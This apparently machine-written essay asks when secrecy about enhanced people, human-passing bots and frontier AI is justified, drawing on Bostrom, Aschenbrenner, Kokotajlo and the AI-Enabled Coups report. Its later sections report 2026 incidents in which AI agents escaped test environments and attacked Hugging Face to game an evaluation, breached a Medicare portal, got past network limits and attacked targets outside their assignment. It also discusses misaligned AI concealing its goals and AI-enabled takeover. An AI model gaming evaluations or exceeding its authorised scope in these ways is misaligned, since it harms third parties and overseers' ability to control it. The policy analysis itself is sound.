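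Those gaps are large, but they are based on very few families who told their children late. There were only ten at the earlier visit, and 22 per cent could mean two mothers out of nine. The parents also chose when to tell their children. Ilioi and colleagues accept that a mother who gets on well with her child may find it easier to be open, in which case the good relationship came before the disclosure. Surrogacy families tended to tell their children early and may have been closer anyway.

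The council might like the finding that uninformed children did as well as the others, but it relies on their mothers' reports because the researchers could not ethically question children who did not know. The finding also does not cover what happens if those children find out at thirty.

*Comparing the psychological outcomes of donor and non-donor conceived people* (2024), a review of 50 studies, found that telling people early that they were donor-conceived appeared to help, but that there was very little evidence about adulthood. In *Perspectives on sperm donor anonymity*, a survey of Belgian donor-conceived adults, more than half had learned at 12 or older, at an average age of 26. Of these late learners, 38 per cent were told by their mothers, 19 per cent heard from third parties and 17 per cent worked it out themselves. Some people now find out from home DNA tests taken to learn about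 distant ancestors. *Direct to consumer genetic testing and gamete donor conception* cites research on accidental discovery in which people often felt that the secrecy had hurt them more than being donor-conceived.

It is too late to tell the enhanced judge before she starts school, but the council can still decide whether she learns that she is enhanced privately from someone who can answer her questions, or from a testing company or a newspaper. Donor conception is an imperfect comparison because it does not give anyone an advantage in examinations or frighten neighbours. If it supports a right to know, that right belongs to the person concerned rather than the public, since parents can tell a four-year-old how she was conceived without making it public.

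### When the enhanced person is a minister

A voter might reply that a finance minister is not a child, and that anyone who asks for power gives up some privacy. Candidates in many countries have to declare their income, and voters often expect to hear about a serious illness. On this view, a minister should not be allowed to hide being enhanced if it affects how she governs.

A person's origin is weak evidence of how they will behave. Candidates declare their income because it may reveal who is paying them. Forcing them to declare their grandparents would be closer to creating a racial register, which a government could later use for worse purposes. Voters most need to know whether the enhanced are acting together. If they are, the public has a right to know who attends their meetings, as it would with a group of bankers or old schoolfriends, but otherwise this reason for naming them doesn't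 apply.

The council could also publish totals without naming anyone. If it announced that seven of the twenty ministers were enhanced, voters would know how far power had shifted. But in a group that small, people would try to guess which seven, and a minister who was not enhanced might take a DNA test to prove it. Once the other unenhanced ministers did the same, anyone who refused would be identified as enhanced. An annual total for all senior posts would be safer but less informative.

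### Counterfeit people

A chatbot that passes for a person has no family or childhood, and it may have no interests that anyone could harm. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in *The Atlantic* in 2023 that passing off such a chatbot as human should be a crime. In a passage quoted in Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*, he called counterfeit people "the most dangerous artifacts in human history" and said they could destroy economies and human freedom. He wanted the law to ban both making and distributing them.

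Dennett compared machines that pass as people to counterfeit money. A forged note cheats the shopkeeper who accepts it, but widespread forgery does more harm by making everyone doubt real notes. He thought trust between people could be damaged in the same way. We naturally treat anything that talks sensibly as having beliefs and wishes, and whoever controls many convincing talkers can exploit that habit. Democracy, he argued, depends on citizens' informed consent, which they cannot give if machines have manipulated what they believe and attend to. He wanted AI companies to build in marks that would expose the fakes, as banknote designers do, and executives to face severe penalties.

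Schliesser (2023), in *Counterfeit digital persons*, calls Dennett's essay alarmist and notes that it is scathing about an AI community full of his admirers. A single chatbot posing as a customer would not bring down civilisation. But the comparison with counterfeit money explains why the public might have a claim even when no one in particular has lost anything. The comparison does not support naming enhanced people, since the enhanced judge is not pretending to be a person.

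Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI accounts to post more than 1,700 comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their opinions. Some of the accounts posed as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some comments, a second program first read the earlier posts of the person being replied to and guessed their age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics, so that the argument could be tailored to them. The forum's rules required people to disclose the use of AI, and the researchers did not ask its members for consent.

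The researchers told the moderators only after finishing the experiment, and the moderators told the members in April. In a draft of the results, the researchers claimed that the AI comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human comments did. After the moderators protested and Reddit threatened legal action, the researchers decided not to publish, and the university warned the lead researcher.

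The researchers had argued that the experiment would not have worked if people had known about the programs, and that the public needed to learn how persuasive such programs are. This argument has some merit, but they could have recruited volunteers who agreed to meet some disguised machines, which is the second-order publicity that Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues recommend for bots. The draft figures are also weak evidence of persuasiveness, because the programs could invent whatever life story suited the argument, which an honest human commenter cannot do, and some of the accounts they persuaded may have been bots too.

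### Laws on identifying machines

Since 2019, California has forbidden using a bot to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote in an election. The Zurich accounts did neither, so a similar experiment might well have been legal in California. A second Californian law, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance. The operator must say clearly that the companion is artificial if a reasonable person could be misled, and must remind any user it knows is a child at least every three hours.

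Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act goes further because it does not depend on a motive. Since 2 August 2026, companies that provide AI systems meant to deal directly with people have had to design them so that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless that is already obvious. Amendments in July 2026 delayed the Act's rules for high-risk systems and gave the makers of existing systems a few more months to put machine-readable marks on generated text, images and sound, but left the duty to disclose in place. The Act exempts systems built purely for scientific research, so it might not have stopped the Zurich experiment either. Police may also use undisclosed bots to investigate crime where the law permits it, but that exception is set out publicly in the statute, just as the rules on unmarked police cars are public.

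China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. Regulators' December 2025 draft required providers to tell users clearly that they were not talking to a person, and to remind them after two hours of continuous use. Shortly before the rules took effect, the *South China Morning Post* reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable custom human-like agents.

All these laws give the right to know to the person in the conversation, who is the one being deceived. A label in the conversation costs very little to provide. People may cooperate less with a machine that is labelled, as the experiments on trust found, but a company has no right to people's trust when it depends on a false belief.

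### If exposure could harm the machine

The argument changes if an artificial being can suffer and people would attack it for what it is. Dennett's own philosophy makes it hard to dismiss the possibility that such a being could suffer. Noetic Engines' blog post *The unimagined preposterousness of counterfeit people* points out that he had spent years arguing against philosophical zombies, imaginary beings that behave exactly like conscious humans but are not conscious. He thought that if no observation could ever tell the two apart, there was no difference. By that reasoning, a perfect counterfeit person would be a person. Dennett could answer that today's chatbots are far from perfect and only seem human in a short exchange. That answer applies to the Zurich accounts, but not to an android who had run a shop for twenty years and raised a child.

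Such an android would have much the same claim to privacy as the enhanced judge. The public should know that androids exist, what they can do and who makes them. A ban on passing as human should punish the manufacturer, since the android did not choose to look human. Neighbours would have no general right to a list of androids' addresses, just as they would have no general right to a list of the clones' addresses in *Never Let Me Go*.

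Unlike the judge, an android may have a manufacturer that can change its goals or take control of it remotely, which could still justify naming individuals. The android's customers and voters would then also be dealing with the manufacturer, which can't cite the android's safety as a reason to stay hidden. They have less reason to ask about an android that nobody else can control.

Somebody would also have to decide which beings can be harmed. An android could refuse an examination on the same grounds as Asimov's Byerley. An examiner bound to secrecy could reduce the harm from the examination, but she would have no accepted test for suffering in a machine. Companies would have a motive to claim that their products could suffer and needed anonymity.

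But most of the machines that now pass for human could identify themselves without this risk, even if they turned out to have feelings. A mob can find an android at its shop and recognize its face, but a booking assistant can say it is a machine at the start of a phone call without revealing its location.

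## Should very capable AI be built in secret?

A company can label every chatbot it sells and still keep a far more capable model for its own use. Its chief executive is then in much the same position as the council. She knows about something that may change who holds power, and she can decide whether anyone else finds out.

A company building very capable AI does not have to hide everything it knows. It has the model's weights, which are the numbers the model acquires in training. They fit in a file, and anyone who copies the file can run the model. The company also has its methods, meaning the ideas and code behind the training. And it has facts about what the model can do, how good the evidence for its safety is, and what the company plans to do with it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom considers such kinds of openness separately in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017).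 He approves of some and worries about others.

### Dangerous knowledge

One reason for secrecy is that true information can help people do harm. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading such information. The information may be specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus, or just a general idea. Once one country has exploded a nuclear bomb, for example, every other country knows that it can be done. Even drawing attention to published facts can be risky, because it can help an attacker learn which of the countless ways to do harm would work.

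An AI company could create all three dangers. If it published a model's weights, terrorists would have the model. If it announced that a new training method had worked, competitors would know what to try. Criminals might learn from a frank safety report that the model was unusually good at breaking into hospital networks.

Hiding things can also give information away. Bostrom points out that an adversary who notices a clumsy attempt to suppress an idea may conclude that it is valuable. Flerov drew a similar conclusion when Western physicists stopped publishing on fission. Peter Wright's *Spycatcher*, which Bostrom calls rather dull, became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

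Bostrom also describes a trap for a country with a large military lead. Suppose its rivals can always spy well enough to stay only one generation behind. If the leader introduces new weapons every year instead of every two years, it stays only one generation ahead, but both sides reach the most destructive weapons twice as fast. He suggests that such a leader might do best to advance as slowly as it can while keeping an acceptable lead. An AI company that relied on secrecy to go faster would be ignoring this advice.

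### Openness and the race

Openness might make AI more dangerous even if no criminal ever used it. Bostrom argues that if every developer had the same algorithms and code, they would differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them would be nearly as advanced as the leader. This would make it harder to work out how to design AI that does what its designers intend, which he calls the control problem.

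Suppose developers can finish the safety work only once the rest of the system is running, and this takes another six months. A company with a year's lead could stop to do the work, but one with two months' lead would fall behind, perhaps behind someone less careful. The more competitors there are, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without safeguards. A small lead also makes it harder to use safety measures that reduce performance. If a safe system ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, only a company well ahead could use it without falling behind.

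This is a good argument for keeping code and methods from competitors, but only if the leader would use its lead to work on safety. It might instead use the lead to get further ahead.

Bostrom still supports some kinds of openness. He thinks people deceive themselves more easily about an AI system's safety than about its abilities, because they get more objective feedback on the abilities, and that outsiders could correct this bias. He considers openness about safety techniques clearly good if it doesn't reveal too much else, and he generally welcomes openness about goals. He thinks openness about capabilities has mixed effects, because it helps society prepare and oversee the developers but may intensify the race.

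### Theft by other states

Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs* (2024), an essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, is about foreign spies. He most fears that China will steal a model capable of doing AI research just before an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems keep speeding up AI research. China could then start its own explosion, and the American lead would vanish. He thinks a lead of one or two years would leave a reasonable margin for safety, but one or two months would leave none.

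Aschenbrenner argued that training methods needed protection even sooner than model weights, because companies were already inventing the methods that would lead to AGI. He estimated that stealing them could help China as much as having at least ten times the computing power. Thousands of employees knew important secrets, and he said a spy could learn some of these secrets at parties in San Francisco. Google DeepMind, which he thought might have the best security, rated itself at level 0 on a scale where level 4 offered some chance of resisting the most capable states.

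He wanted companies to separate, vet and monitor the people who know the details of each breakthrough. Later they would need data centres cut off from the internet, secure rooms for all researchers and help from the government. He accepted that this would slow research, but thought that even if security slowed American companies by a tenth, the country would be better off than if China got everything. He considered it a problem for the government because no company would accept the slowdown alone while its competitors avoided it.

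Aschenbrenner's historical example is a 1940 measurement by the physicist Enrico Fermi, suggesting that graphite could help sustain a nuclear chain reaction. Fellow physicist Leo Szilard pressed for secrecy, and Fermi reluctantly did not publish. In Germany, Walther Bothe measured graphite incorrectly, had no published figure to check against, and concluded that it would not work. The Germans turned to heavy water, which Aschenbrenner calls a decisive mistake. Some historians doubt that Bothe's error mattered so much. Either way, Fermi withheld a technical result, which is much closer to a training method than to the news that a powerful machine exists.

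*Implications of the AI Security Gap* agrees with Aschenbrenner that AI companies are a long way from keeping out foreign states, but warns that security strong enough to do so would greatly slow safety research as well. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that his talk of a national struggle makes the dangerous world he describes more likely. If American officials start to treat AI as a decisive weapon, Chinese officials have more reason to do the same.

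Aschenbrenner also predicted that American companies would leak the key breakthroughs for AGI to China within one to two years, or by about the middle of 2026. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because successful spies keep their work secret and Chinese researchers may make discoveries of their own.

### Fear of the public

Executives may also want secrecy because they fear a backlash. The most serious version of this fear is that voters might demand a law that stops the most careful company while reckless ones, perhaps abroad, carry on. Bostrom mentions technocrats who would rather leave the discussion to scientists and political elites. They believe that public involvement in the European debate over genetically modified crops held up a useful technology. Supporters of direct democracy answer that the stakes are too high to leave the matter to programmers, executives and government insiders.

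Disaster research suggests that officials overestimate panic, but it doesn't show that voters would make good rules for AI. Still, a chief executive who hides a model because voters would shut down her project is hiding it from people entitled to object. Under Luban's version of Kant's publicity test, she could defend hiding the weights from thieves because they have no good claim to them, but she could not dismiss voters on that ground.

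It also matters who gains from the secrecy. In his paper on information hazards, Bostrom warns that policies restricting information have often served special interests. He quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who thought that for many insiders, access to classified information "is the chief source of their power".

### Kokotajlo's argument

Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, argued the opposite in April 2025 in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He thought there was a good chance someone would train AGI, as defined earlier, before the end of the decade.

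Kokotajlo assumes that the leaders of an AGI project will want to hide it and will be able to. He guessed that the public typically heard of a new frontier capability three to nine months after a company first had it. He expected leaders to keep AGI secret for longer while they used it to build more powerful systems. They would fear a backlash and would not want competitors to race harder. Privately, they might also fear being shut down. Since AGI could do much of the research, few people would need to know. Kokotajlo admits that he would be wrong about this if, for instance, AGI had to learn from millions of conversations with customers.

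If leaders hide a very capable AI, only a few dozen people will check whether it is safe. An equally small group of executives and officials will read their reports and decide which warnings to take seriously. Kokotajlo expects even selfish project leaders to involve the White House, because a president who first hears of the project from a whistleblower might close it, while one who has been helping to keep it from China is more likely to call the whistleblower a traitor. Officials will also hesitate to consult outside experts, because any of them might leak.

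Some of the decisions this group would face are not technical. It would have to decide whom the AI should obey if the company and the government disagree, whether the AI should report its owners to the public if they become corrupt, and what to do if the AI complains of mistreatment. The group might also have to choose between its existing model and a slower, more expensive one whose reasoning people could monitor.

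The next premise is that so small a group will miss serious errors. Kokotajlo worries most about a misaligned system, one whose goals differ from those its makers intended, that tries to stop people from noticing. Once such a system is more capable than its makers and they trust it with wide access to their computers, a single failure could be catastrophic. He compares this with rocket engineering, where SpaceX's new rockets still blow up despite well-understood laws of physics and detailed simulations. Its engineers then find the mistake and try again, but AI developers may not get to, and they have no comparable laws for predicting which goals a system will acquire.

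Kokotajlo thinks the most likely result of secrecy is a misaligned superhuman system that the people in charge believe is aligned. He gives rough probabilities for different kinds of failure, but they add up to only 95 per cent and their labels don't match his list, so they are not much use as estimates.

A system that could hide its goals from thirty specialists might also hide them from ten thousand. But outsiders would bring different methods, and their jobs would not depend on what they found. Pozen made the same point about secrets known only to similarly placed officials.

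Kokotajlo's last premise covers the case where the secret project succeeds. If the system is safe and obedient, the people who control it will have unprecedented power. They might use it to take over the American government, or they might start with something smaller. For example, if they feared being prosecuted for reckless decisions made along the way, they could ask the AI how to avoid a trial. Kokotajlo hopes they would share their power, but nobody outside the group could force them to.

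His objection to secrecy therefore applies whether or not the AI turns out to be safe, but only if there is a real alternative in which power stays more widely spread. His critics have attacked this part of the argument most directly.

### Why he changed his mind

Kokotajlo used to think that openness about AGI would be bad for humanity, for much the same reasons Bostrom gives. It would make the race to build AGI closer, and somebody who neglected safety or wanted to seize power might win. He thought the best protection was for good people to build it first.

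He later came to believe that competitors would race as fast as they could whether or not the leader announced its progress, so an announcement would make less difference than he had feared. He also expects the Chinese government to find out what American companies are doing even if the American public does not. He compares this with the Manhattan Project, which Stalin knew more about than Congress did.

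If he is right, a secret AGI project would mainly keep the country's own citizens from knowing about it. The council's position had the same weakness if the neighbouring state already had the list of names. But a foreign government can know that a system exists without being able to copy it. Chinese officials could learn that an American company has AGI and still need its weights or methods.

Kokotajlo also decided he had not worried enough about concentration of power. He now thinks events would be chaotic enough to tempt even well-meaning leaders to abuse their position.

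Kokotajlo now sees options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. He wants the public to know what the most advanced systems can do and to be able to criticise the people making the main decisions. He also wants scientists to be able to study the models and challenge the company's safety case, its argument that the models are not endangering anyone. But he does not want terrorists to get the weights. In Pozen's terms, this would turn a deep secret into a shallow one, because people would know that the company was withholding the weights and why. Kokotajlo proposes reporting rules to achieve this, though he is less confident in them than in his diagnosis.

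Kokotajlo's position is compatible with much of Aschenbrenner's. Both want companies to protect weights from thieves, and Aschenbrenner doesn't argue in his essay for hiding a model's abilities from voters. They disagree about how many people should be involved. Aschenbrenner thinks that probably only dozens of people at a company need to know the details of a given breakthrough, and he wants them isolated and watched. Kokotajlo fears such a small, isolated group. A company could follow both by restricting who knows how to build the model while letting many more people test it, but each tester would be another possible route for spies.

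### Help for competitors

Readers of *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* objected that Kokotajlo had concentrated on China and neglected other American companies. These companies probably do not spy on one another as well as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project, so they would learn more from a public report. One commenter thought they would learn which research directions worked and find it easier to raise money. If they had access to the model, they could also train their own models on its answers. The commenter suspected that the disagreement depended on how much all this would speed up the other companies.

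Another reader replied that the size of the speed-up matters less than whether a closer race would lead American companies to spend less on safety, and whether any such loss would outweigh the benefits of bringing in more people. He thought investors and people in the industry basically know what is going on already. The general public is harder to rouse, because without credible sources people can dismiss the news as hype.

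That reply is strong if the report contains only test results and a safety case, since competitors need much more than a score to copy a model. It is weaker if outsiders can use the model itself. The objector also asked about misuse, since Kokotajlo wanted companies to give thousands of outside researchers access. The suggested answer was to monitor them, and the objector came to agree that this could work well, especially if each researcher had only limited use of the model and people checked a sample of the records. He still saw a 2 to 20 per cent chance that public pressure would do more harm than good to safety spending.

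Another objection in the replies is that openness would not spread power at all. If developers tell the president, power passes to the president. If they announce AGI to everyone and try to set up a democratic process to decide its goals, the government may take over that process, or the process may produce bad results, as elections sometimes do. The commenter thinks nobody has a reliable way to combine the wishes of all humanity, and found stories in which everyone gets a real say "incredibly fantastical".

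This is a fair warning to anyone who thinks publicity is enough, but it sets a very high standard. Congress, courts and voters can restrain a president without representing humanity perfectly, and only if they know there is something to restrain. The commenter's argument is stronger if superhuman AI would make all these institutions powerless at once.

### From exclusive access to control

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, explains how people might lose the power to stop a coup by refusing to help. Anyone who wants to seize a government today needs soldiers to obey, officials to process orders and engineers to keep the power on. Any of them may refuse, and such refusals have stopped many attempts. If AI systems could do all these jobs and were loyal to one person, that person would no longer need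 anyone's cooperation.

Access to the best systems could gradually put a small group in that position. Suppose a few executives have AI that is better than any human at planning, persuasion, hacking and designing weapons, while everybody else has weaker models. They could use huge numbers of copies to increase their influence until they were strong enough to take over. The report also considers systems with a hidden loyalty. Their makers could supply the army with robots that passed every security test and later carried out a coup.

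This is a more complete loss of control than the one facing the council's citizens, because even after eight years the enhanced ministers would need ordinary soldiers and clerks to carry out their orders.

Secrecy would help the plotters because legislators cannot prepare for an ability they have never heard of. But publishing what the system can do would not be enough to stop them, since people can know what a system does and still have no access to it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore recommend sharing the most capable systems among several parties, along with rules against misuse and audits for hidden loyalties. Sharing gives thieves more places to steal from, which is Aschenbrenner's concern. A company could reduce that risk by letting courts, legislators and auditors use a model on its own guarded computers without giving them the weights, as long as the company could not cut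 off their access at will.

### When the news leaks

*AI 2027*, a fictional forecast that Kokotajlo published with four co-authors in April 2025, describes a public that learns about a secret AI model from a leak. A leading American company called OpenBrain uses the model, Agent-4, internally to speed up its research. The company's safety staff find evidence that Agent-4 is misaligned. In October 2027 a whistleblower gives the staff's memo to the *New York Times*, and the public learns of the model and the danger at the same time.

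People are outraged. Congress demands answers, foreign governments protest, and the White House joins the company's leaders on a committee to oversee the project. The story then has two endings. In the first, the committee keeps using Agent-4 because China is close behind, and AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the second, the committee stops using Agent-4, slows down, brings in outside experts and builds a safer system, which leaves a small group in control of a superhuman machine. Kokotajlo refers readers to the first ending for the danger of losing control of AI and to the second for the danger of concentrated power.

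The leak comes early enough to matter, unlike the Great Revelation in *The Time Wanderers*, but a committee makes the decision rather than the public. The committee is under pressure from people who learned of the model only days or weeks before and have no reason to trust anything OpenBrain tells them. The story was written by people who already believed that secrecy was dangerous, so it is no evidence that a real leak would go this way. It does suggest a practical reason for a company to speak before a leak, since the company could publish the evidence of a problem together with a plan for dealing with it.

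### Could a company keep it quiet?

All this assumes that a company could hide AGI for months. One person who replied to Kokotajlo doubts that AGI would be much of a secret, since progress in AI is fairly predictable and everyone knows roughly which problems are next. A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum who worries about a secret intelligence explosion still considers one somewhat unlikely. The company would need enormous data centres, which satellites can see, and a lot of money, which is easier to raise with a product to show. Foreign spies or the company's own staff might also expose the project.

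A reader there was even more doubtful. He expected steady progress instead of a sudden jump, and thought competitors' cheaper models could do much of the same work, so a company would gain less by hiding its best model.

But the writer also explains why AI might make such a secret easier to keep. A company could replace many of its researchers with AI systems, which can't go home or talk to journalists, and whose memory their operators can erase. By Grimes's formula, a secret known to dozens of people lasts far longer than one known to thousands. The formula is no more reliable here than it was for the council, but fewer people would mean fewer leaks. A satellite photograph of a data centre can't show what its computers are doing. People have heard so many exaggerated claims about AI that a whistleblower would need documents to be believed, as Snowden did.

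### What 2026 adds

The two sides disagree about several facts, and events in 2026 bear on some of them. The leak about Claude Mythos is evidence that a company cannot count on choosing when the public learns about its model. It doesn't show that nobody could hide AGI, because people wouldn't know about any models that were successfully hidden.

There is better evidence on whether insiders catch their own errors. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the attack began on 11 July, and OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack on 16 July. This makes Kokotajlo's claim that a small group will miss dangerous behaviour look more plausible. But Hugging Face noticed the attack because it was the victim, so we can't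 infer whether outside scientists reading a safety case would have predicted it.

A company in a close race now seems able to pause, at least briefly, though Bostrom feared it would be impossible. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and in September Reuters relayed a report that it had shelved the planned release of a new model after safety tests. OpenAI had strong competitors close behind at the time. But Bostrom's example was a six-month pause, and a company might not pause for that long if it expected to lose its lead.

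The events of 2026 don't show how much a published test result speeds up a competitor, or how much the Chinese government knows about unreleased American models. Kokotajlo's case for telling the public depends heavily on both. If reports of a model's abilities saved competitors only a few weeks, and China already had most of the information, a company would gain little safety by keeping the reports from voters. If the reports saved competitors a year, Bostrom's argument would apply to capabilities as well as code, and the company would have a reason to show its results to a few independent reviewers first.

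## In what order has the public learned about advanced AI?

Kokotajlo's case for openness depends partly on how late the public hears about new AI systems. His guess of three to nine months, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, came without a list of cases, but enough dated cases now exist for a rough check. They also show that a company can be open about a model in one way and closed in another, because companies have often let people use a model, said what it can do, and admitted what has gone wrong with it weeks or months apart.

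### GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 but released only a much smaller version of it. GPT-2 was a language model, a program trained to predict the next word in a text, and it could continue a paragraph in passable prose. *Better Language Models and Their Implications* (2019) described the model, included samples of its writing and listed possible misuses, such as fake news articles, impersonation and automated spam.

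OpenAI released larger versions in May and August, and the full model on 5 November, 264 days after the announcement. It said then that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This doesn't show whether the caution was worthwhile, because the delay may have prevented some misuse, or there may have been none to prevent. By November the delay was protecting little, since two recent Brown University graduates had published their own version of the full-sized model in August.

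GPT-2 is an early example of a developer disclosing a model promptly but releasing it in stages. For almost nine months, the public could read about what the full model did, but few people outside OpenAI could run it.

### Claude Mythos

Anthropic planned something similar in 2026 but did not control the timing. In late March, a wrong setting in its publishing system left nearly 3,000 internal documents open to anyone, and *Fortune* reported on them. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) describes two drafts of a blog post that differed only in the new model's name, Mythos or Capybara. In the drafts, Anthropic claimed that the model was far ahead of every other model in cybersecurity and warned that models like it would soon exploit software flaws much faster than defenders could respond.

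Anthropic confirmed to *Fortune* that the model existed and called it the most capable it had built. It said selected customers were already testing the model, so some outsiders knew about it before the public did. According to one draft, training had finished, but the company's spokesperson described the model as still in development, which left readers unsure how long it had existed.

The leak probably changed the date of the announcement more than its content. Anthropic had already drafted a public post describing a slow release, starting with a few customers who would try the model on cybersecurity work. In April the company published a system card (a developer's report on a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards) and gave partners access to the model, now called Claude Mythos Preview. The public therefore read the company's boldest claims first, in a draft announcement, and waited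 up to five weeks for the evidence. METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, evaluated the model in March and added an early version to its public chart on 8 May.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI warned people about GPT-6 Astra before releasing it. On 7 August 2026, according to Reuters, the company said it could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level in cybersecurity, the highest in its safety rules. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, OpenAI concluded that the model had reached that level. Two days later it began releasing Astra to selected organisations, with paying users to follow. A small group of testers got the full cyber abilities, and the version for everyone else refuses advanced cyber requests.

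The public thus had 27 days' notice of the possible danger, but important test results came out only after the release had begun. On 28 September, Britain's AI Security Institute reported on tests of an earlier version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, the model completed an attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside its assignment, compared with 6.3 per cent for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Customers use a version with the safeguards on, so they should not expect the same rates, but they might still have wanted to know the results before giving Astra access to their computers.

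On the same day, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. Reuters, relaying the report, said that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Readers learned about the problem and the decision at the same time, from a newspaper. They had no system card showing how often or how badly the model exceeded its scope.

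### Who hears about an incident first

The public heard about July's attack on Hugging Face four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents.

International Business Times' *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* relays OpenAI's short account, in which two of its models escaped a test environment and attacked the platform to cheat on an evaluation. The report METR published on 26 August is very different. METR counted about 1,200 agents, about 700 of which joined the attack, and thought they had mainly been trying to find out how the test was scored. Both accounts can be true, since two models can run as hundreds of agents, but few people who read only the short one would have guessed the scale. The fuller account came 46 days after the attack began and 37 days after OpenAI identified its agents. Some of that delay was worthwhile because it gave outsiders time to investigate.

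The public waited longer to hear about the Medicare case. On 18 June, an AI agent gained access to a portal for Medicare, the American health insurance programme mainly for people over 65. The federal government heard about it 84 days later, on 10 September. The public heard by 25 September. By then, according to the Associated Press, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had probed US government sites over the summer.

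How bad those twelve weeks look depends on when the company noticed what its agent was doing. If it noticed in June, it kept a government agency from checking its own records all summer, a failure that faster reporting would fix. If it noticed in September, it reported promptly but had missed what its agent was doing, and faster reporting would not fix that.

Anthropic had a similar delay. On 30 July it disclosed that Claude models had breached three real organisations during tests that went back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Any breach in April was therefore disclosed three to four months later.

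News of a later incident came out much faster. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got past the limits on its network access. By 25 September, the company had reported this and a pause in work on its most capable models. OpenAI gave the full dates of the pause, 20 September to 1 October, in an 18 November post about its safety measures, according to the Hong Kong technology site unwire.hk. By September, OpenAI was under investigation in the Senate over Hugging Face, which may have encouraged it to report the incident quickly.

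### Theorems from models that nobody else can use

Both companies have also revealed what unreleased models can do by publishing the models' work. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations for fluid flow that carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. On 6 October, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026), OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from the same model. Many came with proofs that a computer could check, and OpenAI warned that the others might contain errors. According to Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem*, the release included progress towards the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians could examine the theorems but could not try the model on their own problems.

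The September claim started a dispute. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) says that OpenAI took up the problem after hearing that rivals were close to a solution, and reportedly ran 10,000 agents on it. Two of those rivals were Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. Buckmaster said OpenAI had used the same approach that he and Alpöge had been pursuing with Claude and OpenAI's own Codex. Others alleged that OpenAI had drawn on unpublished research that mathematicians had shared with its tools. OpenAI strongly denies any wrongdoing. Outsiders can hardly settle the dispute while OpenAI keeps the model and the records of its work private. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger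 solution on 20 November.

Almost nobody noticed, because Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on the same day. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, puts a tight limit on how far the number of primes below a given number can stray from a standard estimate. According to Alpöge's account, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he had the idea of combining two methods that worked in a much simpler setting, and he found the right place to apply them. Claude then made suggestions that astonished him, and near the end it "far outpaced" him.

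Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, had a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis late on Sunday 15 November, when the company was about to sell its shares to the public for the first time. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) says he messaged the chief executive, Dario Amodei, to ask whether he could announce it. The shares began trading on Thursday, and Alpöge published on Friday. Mint's *Claude solved a 150-year-old maths mystery, claims Anthropic researcher* quotes him calling the timing "horrible" and saying that he "just could not live" if he waited longer. Anthropic declined to comment.

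Alpöge disclosed the result himself after five days, and people who bought shares on Thursday did not know about it. Five days is very short for mathematics, where authors often spend months checking a proof before showing it to anyone. It is longer for an investor, although nobody has shown that the news would have changed the price.

The public heard the claim that Claude had helped prove the Riemann hypothesis before learning which version was involved. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* notes that the announcement did not say which version the mathematician had used. By 24 November, Axios was reporting that it was an unreleased research version. Until then, a reader might reasonably have assumed that any customer could have done the same.

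### Checking the proof

Unlike Heinlein's Howard Families, Alpöge could prove what he said without asking anyone to trust him, Claude or Anthropic. He published his argument in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. His library had 17 million lines, which Williams thinks is probably more Lean code than humans have ever written.

A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof after four checks. The first was that the hypothesis had been stated correctly, since a program can give a valid proof of the wrong theorem. The statement came from Mathlib, the shared library of Lean mathematics, where experts had already vetted it. Second, dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result. Third, two separate tools confirmed that the final theorem in Alpöge's library exactly matched the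 one in Mathlib. Fourth, several proof checkers, some written by outsiders in other programming languages, accepted the whole argument. They worked on an exported copy that could not run, in case the original files contained malicious code.

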